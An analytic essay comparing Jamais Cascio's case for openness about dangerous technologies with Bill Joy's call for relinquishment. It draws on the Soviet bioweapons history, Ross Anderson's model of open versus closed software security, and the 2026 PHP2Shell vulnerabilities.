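# Jamais Cascio's "Open the Future": openness or relinquishment as the answer to dangerous technology

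## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

"Open the Future" is a short essay by the futurist Jamais Cascio about how to live with technologies that could do catastrophic harm. It answers Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a magazine article in which Joy called on humanity to give up some research altogether. Both men thought the dangers of artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) were real. Joy wanted people to stop pursuing the most dangerous knowledge behind these fields, while Cascio wanted that knowledge in the open so that many people could study it and help build defences.

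Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. As a graduate student he had written and shared software that grew into Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, and he later worked on the technology behind the programming language Java. This record made it hard to dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Cascio co-founded the website WorldChanging. The copy of his essay at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies is dated 19 February 2004, nearly four years after Wired published Joy's article.

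### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy traced his worry to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record and started reading. The resulting article combines memoir with an argument that starts from self-replication.

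Joy feared technologies that can copy themselves. A bomb goes off only once, but an engineered microbe can multiply, and so might robots or molecular machines built to copy themselves. Joy had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying can knock out a machine or a whole network, and he thought the same failure would be far worse in the physical world. In genetics, he imagined a designed plague that kills selectively, an idea he took from a Frank Herbert novel. In nanotechnology, he imagined "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicators that outcompetes living things and destroys the biosphere. In robotics, he imagined a new species that displaces ours, and he expected enough computing power to make this possible by about 2030. He also thought "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, were likely within 20 years. Those 20 years have passed without one,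 so gray goo now looks like the weakest of his examples.

Joy expected the new technologies to put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require only know-how, not big facilities or rare materials, so he wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also expected governments to have less control over the work, because companies were doing most of it for profit.

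Joy's argument depends heavily on this step, but he asserts it more than he demonstrates it. He gives no example of a small group that had built such a weapon from knowledge alone. However, in *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

Joy considered defensive "shields" against these technologies and rejected them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made up of machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a system from developing an autoimmune disease and attacking the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that building them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He also doubted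 that escaping into space would help, since most people would stay behind and the problems might well follow those who left.

That left relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy thought this was urgent because ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, anyone can copy them, and they cannot be taken back once they are out.

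Joy argues by elimination but considers few options. He works through the autoimmune problem for one speculative shield, then extends the verdict to genetics and robotics in a few sentences, without considering ordinary defences like vaccines. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, complained that he had also left out society. Their example was genetically modified food, which looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until regulators, protesters and shoppers stopped much of it within a few years. The example shows that "no brakes" was an exaggeration, but this kind of pressure works on companies because they need customers, and it wouldn't restrain someone building a plague in secret.

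### How he would enforce it

Joy knew that policing relinquishment would be hard. Nuclear weapons had been easier to police because their military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and radioactivity made tests easier to detect. The newer technologies have no such separation between uses. He therefore wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering both physical sites and cyberspace. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and suggested new protections for intellectual property so that companies would accept inspections.

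Joy's proposal also required scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at high personal cost. He linked this to an appeal by Hans Bethe, a veteran of the atomic bomb project, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Individual refusals of this sort seemed weak to Brown and Duguid, given the size of the threat.

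Joy also asks for transparency, and he says outright that verification needs it. He means transparency about which laboratory is doing what, and whether the work is legitimate. Cascio's remedy is mostly about publishing know-how. An inspector can find out that a factory is growing anthrax without anyone publishing instructions for growing it. Readers can also learn a method from a journal article without anyone finding out which of them go on to use it. A government could demand both kinds of openness or only one, so someone who wants laboratories open to inspection hasn't thereby agreed that dangerous methods should be published.

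### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's best evidence that relinquishment can work is the American decision to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. On his account, the United States realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so inventing them would arm rogue states and terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then put the renunciation into a treaty. Joy applies the same reasoning to the new technologies on a larger scale, and with biological weapons it had apparently already succeeded.

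Nixon gave a different reason in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He said that germ warfare has massive, unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable effects and might cause global epidemics, and he didn't mention copying. The case study behind the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

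The United States gave up its biological weapons without giving up microbiology, or even the study of how germs could serve as weapons, and this matters more than why it acted. It destroyed its entire stockpile over about three years but continued defensive research, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Nixon's written order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where defence required it. Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge therefore goes well beyond his own precedent.

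The Soviet Union cheated on the convention, which it had signed in 1972 and ratified in 1975, the year the treaty took effect, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that sometime between 1969 and 1971, around the time Nixon was shutting down the American programme, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger one around genetic engineering. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant and drifted over the city of Sverdlovsk. The work continued until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted to it and ordered it to stop, but Russian officials have since denied it again. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*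 calls it by far the largest programme of its kind that any nation has undertaken.

Each of Joy's enforcement tools gets a test here, and the results are mostly bad for him.

- **Setting an example.** The United States let American and foreign reporters watch the disposal of its weapons. A Soviet delegation toured the former facilities in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit had been superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg about compulsory KGB briefings, at which they heard that the American programme was still running in secret. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew better.
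- **Scientific conscience.** The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the country's leading scientists, lobbied for the new programme. Former colleagues said he had little interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for biology. Zilinskas passes on a remark of his, possibly apocryphal, about dealing with the Communist Party's Central Committee: ten new drugs would win no funding, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". An oath would have had to compete with that.
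- **Whistleblowing.** This one did work, slowly. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, reached the West in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. By the Federation of American Scientists' account, Russia has since made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme.
- **Verification.** Joy took comfort from the work already done on verifying the convention, but the convention still has no way to verify compliance. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said so again in December 2026, in a message covered by The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Verification is one of seven subjects that a working group has spent four years on, and after its August session the group had five negotiating days left, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports.

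The Soviet programme undoubtedly existed, but claims about its leaders' motives call for caution. The documents remain classified, and Zilinskas relies largely on scientists from the civilian side who never had the clearance to know the reasons for their leaders' decisions.

Part of Joy's case still holds. The American renunciation shows that a state can give up a terrible weapon without waiting for its rival. Joy wanted treaties with inspections, so a treaty without them is a poor test of his proposal. Open Western publications also helped the Soviet programme, which is awkward for Cascio's case. Some of the former weapons scientists said that an article and a book by the American scientist Theodor Rosebury, published soon after the Second World War, were the main reason their government expanded its work in the 1950s. Soviet biologists later followed the birth of genetic engineering through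 Western journals and learned a lot from them, but publication gave the West no warning of the Soviet programme.

Supporters of openness can reply that secrecy was the real problem. According to Zilinskas, the new weapons were attractive partly because other countries wouldn't know about them and so couldn't prepare a defence. That seems right, but the information those countries lacked was about what was being done. This supports inspections and protection for defectors, which Joy also wanted, but gives little reason to publish methods. The case is evidence about whether states keep their promises, but it offers almost none about Joy's central fear, a small group working from published knowledge, since it took a superpower with a network of secret institutes to do all this.

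### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil had first alarmed Joy about the dangers, and he often defended Joy against people who thought they were fantasy, but he disagreed with Joy's remedy. He accepted that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of a responsible answer. He thought that giving up all technology, as the Unabomber Theodore Kaczynski had demanded, was neither desirable nor feasible, and that giving up a whole field was untenable as well. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from thousands of separate projects that keep making things smaller, so there is no single programme to cancel. The same research produces both the benefits and the dangers, so a broad ban would stop cancer patients' treatments. It would also drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

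Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous capabilities and keeping the rest of the field. One example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. Under a design called the Broadcast Architecture, each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil concedes that this is impossible in biology, so the safeguard applies to machines that nobody has built but not to the pathogens that he and Joy both expected first.

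Kurzweil answered the claim that defences would come too late by pointing to computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. Joy had already said that a computer virus at worst disables machines. Kurzweil replied that a deadly threat would provoke a far more intense response, which is plausible, but that response could still come after many people had died. He claimed less for his own proposal, fine-grained relinquishment, in a letter to Wired quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post that collects several of the published letters. He wrote that it wouldn't solve the problem by itself but would buy time to develop defences. Their positions were close enough that in 2005 the two men jointly objected to the publication of the 1918 flu genome.

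The Biological Weapons Convention is a fairly narrow ban that forbids weapons but allows medical and defensive research, and it still failed to stop the Soviet programme. Its narrowness may even have made cheating easier. Joy observed that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell apart from legitimate work, and a narrow ban allows a lot of legitimate work that looks similar to what it forbids. A ban on the whole field would be easier to check, because any laboratory working in it would be in violation. But it would also end the field's medical research, and neither Joy nor Cascio found a way around this trade-off.

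*Responses to Joy in Wired* quotes a further difficulty that the novelist Vernor Vinge raised on the same letters page. He liked Kurzweil's talk of granularity but added, "Categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad." If catching illegal nanotechnology takes nanotechnology, somebody has to keep it in order to police everyone else, and the ban gives the enforcers a monopoly. Vinge didn't develop the thought, and it won't apply to every ban, because an inspector can find a fermentation plant without using any banned technology. But Nixon's order left a small version of the problem in place by allowing offensive research for the sake of defence. Zilinskas notes that in the Soviet Union offensive and defensive work went on side by side, often in the same institutes.

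## Cascio's case for openness

Cascio debated Joy in April 2000, the month Joy's article came out. According to Cascio's *Open the Future* (2004), Joy called for a top-down international regime to control AI and nanotechnology much as states control nuclear weapons. Cascio thought this was a Cold War answer to a world in which fairly small groups could do advanced work, and he proposed openness instead. He reused the essay's title for the website he started in March 2006, according to the Institute for the Future's page *What We Do*.

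Cascio may have written the essay for a magazine issue that was never printed. Whole Earth planned to devote its spring 2003 issue to the singularity, a supposed period when greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast to foresee. The magazine folded first, but selected articles from the issue went online, as Rukavina notes in *What happened to Whole Earth?* Cascio's essay fits the issue's subject and timing, since the latest event he dates is from early 2003. In a mailing-list message of December 2002, the novelist Charlie Stross named Vinge, Bruce Sterling, Cory Doctorow, Jaron Lanier and himself among the invited writers, and said there were quite a few more. Cascio could have been one of them, but Stross doesn't name him, so the connection is only a guess.

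### The argument

Cascio begins with two camps that took the singularity seriously. Enthusiasts thought it was inevitable and would bring abundance, while opponents expected catastrophe and wanted to control or eliminate the technologies behind it. He thought both camps wrongly treated people as powerless. His own argument has six premises:

1. Bans drive dangerous work underground, into government agencies, political movements and corporations that answer to nobody. He names the US National Security Agency, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the agricultural company Monsanto.
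2. Rivalry between states defeats treaties. No state will risk falling behind in technologies this powerful, and Cascio expects the fear of a "singularity gap" to dwarf the "missile gap" of the early nuclear arms race.
3. People who want to do harm will get the technology however hard governments try to restrict it.
4. If knowledge enables the danger, it also enables the defence.
5. Many independent examiners find more flaws than a few employees do. Cascio thinks open-source programmers have already demonstrated this by writing software that is harder to attack.
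6. Openness checks monopoly and hype, because companies find it harder to corner a market or oversell a product when anyone can read the plans.

He concludes that developers should publish how these technologies work, so that millions of people can look for errors and prepare defences.

Cascio's case against bans is uneven. The Soviet Union decided to build its biological weapons programme before the treaty that banned such work, so the programme is not a clear example of a ban driving work underground. Two of Cascio's own examples, the National Security Agency and Monsanto, have the same problem, since nobody had banned their work. The Soviet case fits his point about rivalry better, although the American renunciation of biological weapons counts against that point.

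Cascio also accuses those who favour restriction of reserving the technology for "a power elite". The charge doesn't quite fit Joy, who wanted everyone to stop. It would apply if enforcing a ban required someone to keep the banned technology, as Vinge suspected, but Cascio doesn't make that argument.

When Cascio says that malicious groups will get the technology anyway, he treats access as all or nothing. Restrictions that eventually fail may still delay an attacker by several years, and defenders could use that time. Kurzweil defended his narrower proposal on these grounds. To answer him, Cascio would have to show that restriction slows defenders at least as much as attackers. He believes it does, but he offers little evidence outside software.

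Cascio's argument depends mostly on his claim that knowledge also enables the defence, which doesn't follow from Joy's term. A "knowledge-enabled" attack needs no large facilities, but the defence against it may well need them. Suppose a journal prints a method for making a virus more contagious. One person with a laboratory might be able to use it, but protecting people would take a vaccine, trials, factories and many nurses. Knowledge helps people design the vaccine but helps much less with testing, making and giving it. Cascio's inference works best where the defence is itself information, like a software repair that users can download, so it could hold for some technologies and not others.

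Cascio's claims about speed seem to be in tension. He favours openness partly because knowledge grows faster as it spreads, and he calls openness "a key engine for innovation". But he also warns that tools change faster than culture, and that this gap will widen as a singularity approaches. Faster innovation would presumably widen it further. He could reply that an informed public adapts more quickly, but he doesn't say so, and it isn't obvious that the public would keep up.

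### His answer about terrorists

Cascio acknowledges that terrorists and dictators will use published information to make weapons. But he argues that they already do so despite restrictions, and that openness would add millions of people who understand the technology and want to help "detect, defend and respond". He expects a terrorist to misuse biotechnology eventually, and he trusts large numbers of outsiders to find a defence faster than officials who worry about being blamed.

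Cascio supports his case for openness with the example of computer viruses. Keeping the public ignorant of how software works doesn't stop viruses, he argues, but it gives a knowledgeable few power over everyone else and lets companies deny that their products have defects. Publishing the source code may help "a few minor sociopaths" write new viruses, but it also lets many users find and repair the flaws.

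This is a claim about the net effect, which is fair to make because any policy will leave some attackers able to act. However, Cascio never estimates how many extra attacks publication would cause or how many it would prevent. He says only that openness would stop "many" viruses. Stopping many is a good result when each remaining virus causes only some lost files and lost time. But a single failure to stop an engineered plague could outweigh all the successes, and Cascio thinks these technologies may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

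### Several kinds of openness

Cascio's practical proposals are much milder than his argument. He suggests five first steps and calls them half-measures:

1. Lift the restrictions that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 on what scholars may discuss or publish.
2. Have public institutions use open-source software, so that citizens can see the code behind government, above all in electronic voting.
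3. Put publicly funded research in the public domain.
4. Change copyright and other intellectual property law so that it rewards invention and stops giving companies profits for a century or more.
5. Persuade those who develop the powerful technologies to open their research to the public.

A reader could accept most of this and still agree with Joy about dangerous research, because voting software and shorter film copyrights have little to do with plagues or other weapons. Cascio calls the opening of research by its developers "in many ways, the critical step". He is right, because a dangerous method might get out at this step, but he makes no exceptions to it.

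One problem with Cascio's case is that he uses "openness" for several different policies. Sometimes it means publishing know-how, so that anyone can learn how a technology works. Sometimes it means letting outsiders inspect what an institution is doing, which is closer to the transparency Joy wanted from laboratories. It can also mean letting people take part. Cascio's example is Folding@Home, where tens of thousands of volunteers lend their computers to calculate how proteins fold, which they can do without learning any biology. In the arguments about copyright and public research, openness is about who owns the results. By the end of the essay, it is a political ideal, and Cascio writes that the best way to get decisions that serve everyone is "to let us all decide".

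Evidence for one of these policies has little bearing on the others. Cascio's general slogan, that people are safer "when more of us can see what's going on", is most convincing when applied to inspection, but his argument against Joy depends on it being true of know-how too.

### CivilDefense@Home

The essay's one worked example begins in early 2003, when the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was upgrading its air-quality monitors to detect certain germs that terrorists might release. Cascio believed that rapid analysis of air samples required enormous processing time, which limited both the number of monitors and the variety of germs they could detect. After a detection, officials would need more time to confirm it and then to work out which treatments might help.

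Cascio imagined a project called "CivilDefense@Home" that, like Folding@Home, would use millions of home computers, which would process the monitors' data instead of a few overloaded supercomputers. This network would check for a wider range of germs and quickly confirm anything suspicious. Any biotechnology researcher with time to spare could then download the data and start on a countermeasure, while government laboratories carried on with their own work. Cascio accepted that some people would duplicate each other's efforts, but thought the wider range of expertise would make up for it.

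The upgrade he describes belonged to BioWatch, the federal programme for detecting airborne biological attacks, and computing power was almost certainly not what limited it. BioWatch's collectors draw air through filters, which staff pick up by hand, usually once a day, and take to a laboratory. Technicians extract any DNA and test it for a short list of germs. A result can come more than a day after a release, and most of the delay comes from waiting, transport and laboratory work. A home computer can't do any of this work, and more processing power wouldn't lengthen the list of germs much, because the laboratory needs a suitable test for each one.

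Even with instant digital sensors, an alarm would be a harder job for volunteers' computers than protein folding. Folding@Home can wait for them to return their pieces of a huge calculation, but an alarm has to work quickly. An attacker could also join the network and send back false results. The organisers could guard against this by giving each piece to several computers and comparing the answers, but that would lose some of the speed Cascio hoped to gain.

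The better part of the proposal is sharing data after a detection. This doesn't depend on home computers, and outside researchers might notice something that a government laboratory had missed. Detailed data on an engineered germ could help someone copy it, but the germ would already be in the air by then, so the case for sharing is much stronger than it would be for an unused weapon design.

### A limit on openness

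Cascio was more cautious when he wrote about molecular manufacturing, the building of products molecule by molecule. He sketched four policy scenarios for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), and Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology* quotes two of them at length. Each scenario pairs centralised or distributed rule-making with either a precautionary approach to the technology or a preference for going ahead.

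Cascio called the world with distributed rules and a preference for going ahead "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse" because he thought it could end either way. Widespread knowledge might help more people recognise and respond to accidents and threats, or it might let angry individuals "unleash destruction without warning, from anywhere". In the world with distributed rules and precaution, he imagined a knowledgeable public using the technology against poverty, hunger and global warming, and watching anyone who sought power through it. He considered this world the least likely of his four.

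Cascio admitted to a bias towards "Open Source Heaven", but he also wrote that humanity "wouldn't last long" if everyone knew how to build a device that could destroy the planet at the push of a button. He added that some arguments about advanced molecular manufacturing described a threat close to that scale. This concedes a lot to Joy, because it means openness is the right policy only up to some level of destructive power. The dispute is then about which technologies exceed that level, and Cascio doesn't say how anyone would recognise them in advance.

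He also gave a better reason to distrust secrecy than any in the 2004 essay. A secret project may leak to committed attackers while the people who could help with the defence still know nothing about it. Society then has the risks of openness "without any of the benefits". The argument depends on how often projects leak and to whom. It does not apply to a project that never leaks. If a project will probably leak, it might be better to brief the defenders early, either by publishing everything or by telling a few hundred vaccine researchers in confidence.

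### The Reversibility Principle

In March 2006 Cascio proposed a rule for technologies that promise benefits but might do serious harm. *Proactionary principle*, an archived encyclopedia entry, lists his article as "The Open Future: The Reversibility Principle", dated 6 March. He offered the rule as a middle way between the precautionary principle, which holds a technology back while its safety is in doubt, and the proactionary principle, which favours the freedom to innovate and considers what is lost by restricting it.

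Under Cascio's reversibility principle, decisions about developing or deploying a potentially dangerous technology should have "a strong bias" towards being able to step back if harm becomes more likely. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), a blog post, quotes the full text. Decision-makers should base their view of the harms on science, but also allow for unintended uses, interactions with existing systems and the benefits lost by holding back. They should reconsider the decision as they learn more. Cascio's example was genetically modified organisms, which he wanted engineers to design so that people could remove them from the environment if problems emerged.

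Cascio doubted whether reversal is always possible and whether anyone can foresee the outcomes, so he presented the principle as a heuristic for making people consider how to reverse a decision. The blogger also objected that corporations might not withdraw a profitable technology, that basement laboratories would supply whatever the law forbade, and that armed forces never give up a weapon once they have it. The United States did renounce biological weapons, which counts against the last objection.

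The principle is hard to reconcile with openness, because nobody can unpublish a method. In the same year, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) proposed a more formal version of the idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he argued, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. Withholding a dangerous method works in a similar way. It slows research and leaves fewer people working on defences, but the researchers can still publish later.

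Cascio could reply that his principle covers the development and deployment of technologies and doesn't mention publication. He could also point out that secrecy may do irreversible harm if an attack comes while the defenders are still ignorant, and that his principle counts lost benefits. Both replies are reasonable, but they require judging each method before its release, whereas in 2004 he recommended openness for whole fields.

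### Bias and consent

Cascio spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2007. The institute IEET hosts the text of the talk on its website, along with the 2004 essay. He repeated his earlier argument about defence, in places almost word for word, and added the global response to SARS as evidence. He also gave two reasons for openness that have little to do with attackers.

One of Cascio's reasons for openness was hidden bias. He argued that software always reflects its makers' choices and assumptions, often without their noticing. Even when a program evolves by automatic trial and selection, a person has chosen the goal and decided what counts as success. He imagined glasses that overlay information on the street and make a sponsor's competitors harder to see. He expected people to know that an intelligent machine had biases but worried that they wouldn't be able to see which ones. Its creators might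 sincerely claim to have everyone's best interests in mind but understand those interests differently from the public. He therefore thought trust required transparency, which in turn required openness.

Unlike the argument about defence, this one holds even where published knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. But it supports examination by people independent of the makers, which doesn't require publishing to everyone. Cascio's own example also shows that reading the code may not be enough. He noted that evolved software can remain opaque to human observers, so an examiner might read every line and still miss the bias.

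His other new reason was democratic consent. He told the audience that if a singularity would transform everyone's life, it would be "profoundly unethical" to bring it about without involving everyone. Talk of friendly AI would mean nothing if only the few hundred people in the room decided what it meant. He wanted at least a much wider public conversation, and preferably to "open source" the singularity, with millions of people examining and helping to create the software. He admitted that he didn't know how to make the process democratic, but said that those working towards a singularity should put at least as much effort into this as into the technology.

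But consent can conflict with publication, because a public with a real say might vote to keep some research secret, or to stop it altogether, as Joy wished. Cascio closed by defining "open" as transparent, participatory, available to all and full of options. He seems to have expected all four to come together, but a democracy could choose transparency and participation and still vote against availability to all.

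### His recent views on AI

Cascio's later essays on AI focus more on the companies and institutions that run it than on terrorists. In November 2023 he answered a question about life in 2040 from the research centre Imagining the Digital Future. The two main uncertainties he saw were whether people will be able to see and choose the part AI plays in their lives, and whether AI will be able to recognise and refuse instructions that would break the law or violate human rights. He took the second idea from American military training, which teaches service members to refuse illegal orders.

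These uncertainties gave him four scenarios. He thought the healthiest was "Careful Choices", in which people have a choice and AI can refuse. In "AI as Infrastructure", people have a choice but AI obeys every instruction. "Angel on the King's Shoulder" is a benevolent dictatorship in which leaders use AI as an ethical guide and the public has little say. Cascio found the worst scenario, in which people have no choice and AI can't refuse, "depressingly close" to the 2020s. That was a little harsh even in 2023, since companies had already trained chatbots to refuse some requests. He didn't expect AI to cause a cataclysm on its own, and thought any disaster would probably come from its operators' greed and short-term decisions.

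In January 2026 he turned to resilience, the ability of people and societies to cope when things go wrong. Cascio (2026) argued that resilience needs people who think critically, share ideas freely and know how a system works and might fail. He thought current AI could weaken all of this. He expected advanced machine minds to be valuable later in the century and did not oppose AI in general. But he predicted that most people would tolerate current AI, much as they tolerate internet advertising, while a knowledgeable minority found ways to block it.

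In 2004, Cascio was counting on openness to let millions of people learn how dangerous technologies work and volunteer to defend against them. If AI is wearing away critical thinking, fewer people will be able to do that, however much developers publish. Cascio doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and a small group of capable examiners might still be enough. He now puts more hope in better tools than in the public, and suggests that the best way out of "the era of bad AI" may be for someone to build good AI. He doesn't say in either essay whether its makers should let everyone download it.

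## Whether published knowledge helps defenders more than attackers

In an invented example, 10 attackers can use a dangerous method while it is secret, and each has a 10% chance of success. After publication, 100 attackers can try, but defenders also know more, so each attacker's chance falls to 1%. The expected number of successes is one either way, and the chance of at least one success barely changes, from about 65% with secrecy to 63% with openness.

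Cascio's premise that knowledge enables defence is true in this example, since publication makes each attacker ten times less likely to succeed. But publication also creates ten times as many attackers, so people are barely any safer. Openness makes people much safer only if it cuts each attacker's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers. That depends on the knowledge's offence-defence balance, meaning whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

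| Policy | Attackers | Chance for each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 10 | 10% | 1 | 65% |
| Openness, weak defence | 100 | 2% | 2 | 87% |
| Openness, break-even | 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| Openness, strong defence | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% |

For ordinary computer crime, the expected number of successes is a reasonable guide. For an engineered plague, where a single success could be catastrophic, the last column matters most, and even 39% would be far too high. To reduce the chance of any success to 1%, defenders would have to hold each attacker's chance of success to about 0.1% if there were 10 attackers, and to about 0.01% if there were 100.

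The table also assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, which isn't true if they all face the same defence. Suppose 100 attackers face a single vaccine that has a 1% chance of failing against all of them and otherwise stops them all. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of any success is only 1%. The case for openness as a protection against catastrophe is therefore much stronger if openness produces a shared defence than if it makes each target slightly harder to attack.

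### Anderson's model

Cascio took most of his evidence from software. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson concluded that, in an ideal case, openness makes no difference to software security in the long run because it helps attackers and defenders equally.

His model starts with how testers find bugs. If bug number i causes a failure in a fraction Eᵢ of random tests, the chance that testers have still missed it after t tests is e^(−Eᵢt). This shrinks quickly for common bugs and slowly for rare ones, so testers clear out the common bugs first and the rare ones remain. Anderson showed that, over a wide range of t, the chance of a failure on the next test is roughly

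E ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with (a lower K means better code). The failure rate falls this slowly because a well-tested program still has a long tail of rare bugs. The number of bugs with a failure rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε. Multiplying by the rate ε and by the chance of survival e^(−εt), then adding up over all the rates, gives K/t. In practice, a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

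Suppose that closing the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, and that λ is 5. If developers test open code for 10,000 hours, an attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a hole. If the code is closed, developers find only as many bugs in 10,000 hours as they would in 2,000 hours with open code. Someone who could read the code would find one of the remaining bugs in about 2,000 hours, but the attacker can't read it and takes five times as long. The attacker therefore still needs about 10,000 hours, because λ slows testing and attack by the same factor.

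A company gains an advantage at first if its own testers can read the code and outsiders can't. Anderson argued that the outsiders' work soon outweighs this advantage, because a large commercial product may have dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a 2005 version of the argument by Anderson, sets out four assumptions: there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and follow the same distribution, people find them at random, and developers fix each one as soon as anyone finds it.

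The model describes how hard flaws are to find but leaves out how many people look for them. Opening a program may attract more testers and so raise t, which is what Cascio's hopes for distributed scrutiny depend on. It may also attract more attackers, as in the invented example. Anderson's symmetry therefore doesn't refute Cascio, but it does mean that being able to read the code doesn't by itself favor defenders.

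### What tips the balance

Anderson did not claim that real systems are ideal. He wanted people to look for whatever breaks the symmetry between attackers and defenders, and he found some factors that favor attackers and others that favor defenders.

Some considerations favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect strangers to read their work. Companies often keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act, so a threat of disclosure can speed up repairs. It doesn't always work. When Anderson's team gave one company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, the company's departments spent the whole time arguing about whose fault it was.

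Other departures favour the attacker. Anderson compared defenders to sheriffs in the Wild West, who must guard every bank while the bandits can choose one. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, so a dull component may get little attention from them but a great deal from an enemy government. Anderson pointed out that security depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, not the scrutiny it could get, which is a good answer to Cascio's appeal to millions of potential examiners.

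Defenders are worse off when a system has many bugs that are each hard to find. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance of having fixed the attacker's bug is roughly one in a thousand. This hurts defenders whether the code is open or closed, but it means that finding and publishing flaws one at a time may achieve very little. Anderson reports a "disturbing argument" by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that it may even do harm, because it makes unpatched programs trivial to attack and leaves patched ones hardly any safer, since so many other flaws remain.

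If bugs resemble each other, publishing one can help either defenders or attackers. Once attackers had learned to exploit one common kind of memory error, programmers built tools that block the whole class, which is the kind of common defence that openness needs. But the machines that banks use to protect cash-card PINs had survived for years partly because few outsiders knew or cared how they worked. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its protective value.

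### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. In one, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind incomplete data that PHP would later treat as valid.

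The flaws affected every version since 2012, so for 14 years anyone could have found them by reading the code. In 2024, the first external audit in years came close to finding them. Mihail Kirov, one of the auditors, recalls in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two problems in this part of PHP, and that the audit filed one as a crash. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) adds that a developer working on the audit's findings then noticed the first signs of the memory problem. The security team considered several repairs, but each had serious drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The team was small, worked by consensus and knew of no working attack, so the repair stalled. The foundation calls this "a structural failure". The fix took about two years, whereas Anderson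 assumed that developers fix bugs as soon as they find them.

AI then made the search much easier. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. Pearlman (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that Calif had worked with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. When several teams can find the same old bug within weeks, attackers can probably find it too, so defenders could no longer rely on it going unnoticed.

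The defenders kept the flaw secret for about ten weeks while they prepared a repair that changed some 200 files, and they got the repair to the largest web hosts before the public release. On 20 October, two days before the planned release date, the flaws' identification numbers started circulating online. According to Pearlman, Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day.

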